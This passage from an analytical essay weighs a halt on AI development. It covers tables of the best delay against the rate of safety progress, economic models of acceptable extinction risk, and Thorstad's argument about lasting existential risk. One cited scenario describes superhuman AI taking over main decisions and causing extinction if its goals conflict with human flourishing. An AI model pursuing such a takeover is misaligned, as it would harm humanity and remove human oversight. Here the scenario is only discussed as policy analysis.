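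The rate matters in a way that is easy to get backward. With a starting risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, slower research means a *longer* ideal delay, because the risk stays high and there is still something to gain by waiting:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay if the halt is harmless | Best delay if the halt adds 1 point of risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | None |
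| 5% | 46 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 29 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 7 years | 4 years |

If controlling AI is so hard that research removes only 1% of the danger each year, a halt should last most of a century if it is harmless, but shouldn't happen at all if it is slightly dangerous. MIRI expects the problem to be hard, so it thinks a halt may have to last decades. On these numbers, a halt most needs to be safe when the problem is hard. If research is quick, a halt of a few years is worthwhile even if it does some harm.

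I think the rate of safety progress deserves more argument than it gets. People who put the risk from AI at 10% and at 50% can agree on a halt of several years if they agree that safety research works. But two people who both put it at 20% may reach opposite conclusions about a halt if one expects the risk to halve each year and the other expects it to fall by a hundredth.

### What economic models add

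Economists have asked how much existential risk is worth accepting for the wealth AI might bring. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity. In their scenario, AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people takes over the main decisions, then either creates enormous abundance or, if its goals conflict with human flourishing, causes extinction, immediately or later. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk can't be eliminated.

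The result depends mostly on how much extra income can improve a life. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6, in arbitrary units, and a person can either keep that life or accept some chance of death in exchange for riches.

- If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, it never stops rising. A 55-fold increase in income brings a year of life to about 10, and the person should accept up to a 40% chance of death, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. A millionfold increase brings it to nearly 20 and justifies a risk of about 70%.
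- If well-being has a ceiling at 7, no fortune is worth more than a 1 in 7 chance of death, or about 14%.

Growiec and Prettner's cautious result assumes a degree of risk aversion they consider realistic and a limit on how good life can be at any moment. They say the result reverses only without that limit, as in a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Even then, their planner would pay a lot to make AI safer. In Jones's model, a society whose well-being rises with the logarithm of income accepts about a one in three chance of extinction in exchange for decades of very fast growth, but a far smaller chance if the value of extra income diminishes faster.

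Jones also found that the prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk. A rich person gets little from another million dollars, but another healthy decade may be worth nearly as much as the previous one. In the example with the ceiling, doubling the length of life makes a successful gamble worth 14, compared with 6 for not gambling, and raises the acceptable risk from 14% to 57%. The economic case for caution is therefore strong when the promised benefit is wealth but much weaker when it is a cure for aging, which is also the benefit that most strongly supports hurrying on the person-affecting view.

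None of this quite tests the case for a halt. The planner who weighs abundance against extinction is deciding whether to take the gamble at all or how much to pay for better odds, whereas a halt postpones the gamble in the hope of improving the odds. If extra income matters less as people get richer, then getting it ten years late is a small loss compared with a few percentage points of extinction risk. But the planner's willingness to pay for safety doesn't show that stopping AI development is the best way to spend the money. Growiec and Prettner recommend spending much more on safety and alignment research.

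Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a comparison. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. At that rate, averting the 6.35 points of extinction risk in the worked example would be worth about 85% of a year's output. A halt that left existing AI in use would cost far less than that in its first year, but several decades of lost growth could easily cost more.

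### If the future stays dangerous

On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse than delay because humanity's future could be very long. The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out in 2023 that people who believe existential risk is high have less reason than others to expect such a long future. If every century is dangerous, humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this one, so less would be lost if it went extinct now.

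In the simplest version, each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r* in expectation, counting this century and those that may follow. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*, the value of one century, which is valuable but far less than a billion years. The gain is the same whether the risk is 1% or 50% a century, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but makes survival worth proportionally less.

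The worked example treats delay as a hundredth as bad as extinction. If existential risk stays at 0.1% a year whatever happens with AI, humanity can expect about another thousand years, and a ten-year halt that wasted those years entirely would be a loss of 0.01, which matches the example. If the lasting risk is 1% a year, humanity can expect only about a hundred years, so the same halt would be a loss of 0.1, and continuing would be better. The true losses would be smaller, because the years during a halt would still have value. If they were half as good as the years after superintelligence, the loss at 1% annual risk would be 0.05, and halting would still be better, though only by 0.0135.

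Advocates can reply that the danger is temporary. If a safe superintelligence protected people from pandemics, war and rival AI systems, the future could be enormously long after all, and almost everything would depend on getting through the transition. This is the standard answer to Thorstad and a reasonable hope, but it needs evidence of its own, and the 2026 panel's forecasts provide little. The answer also limits how long a halt should last. If superintelligence would end the other dangers, every year without it carries avoidable risk, so a halt should end once research no longer removes risk faster than delay adds it.

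Thorstad's objection leaves the interests of people already alive untouched, because extinction would kill them however short humanity's later history would have been.
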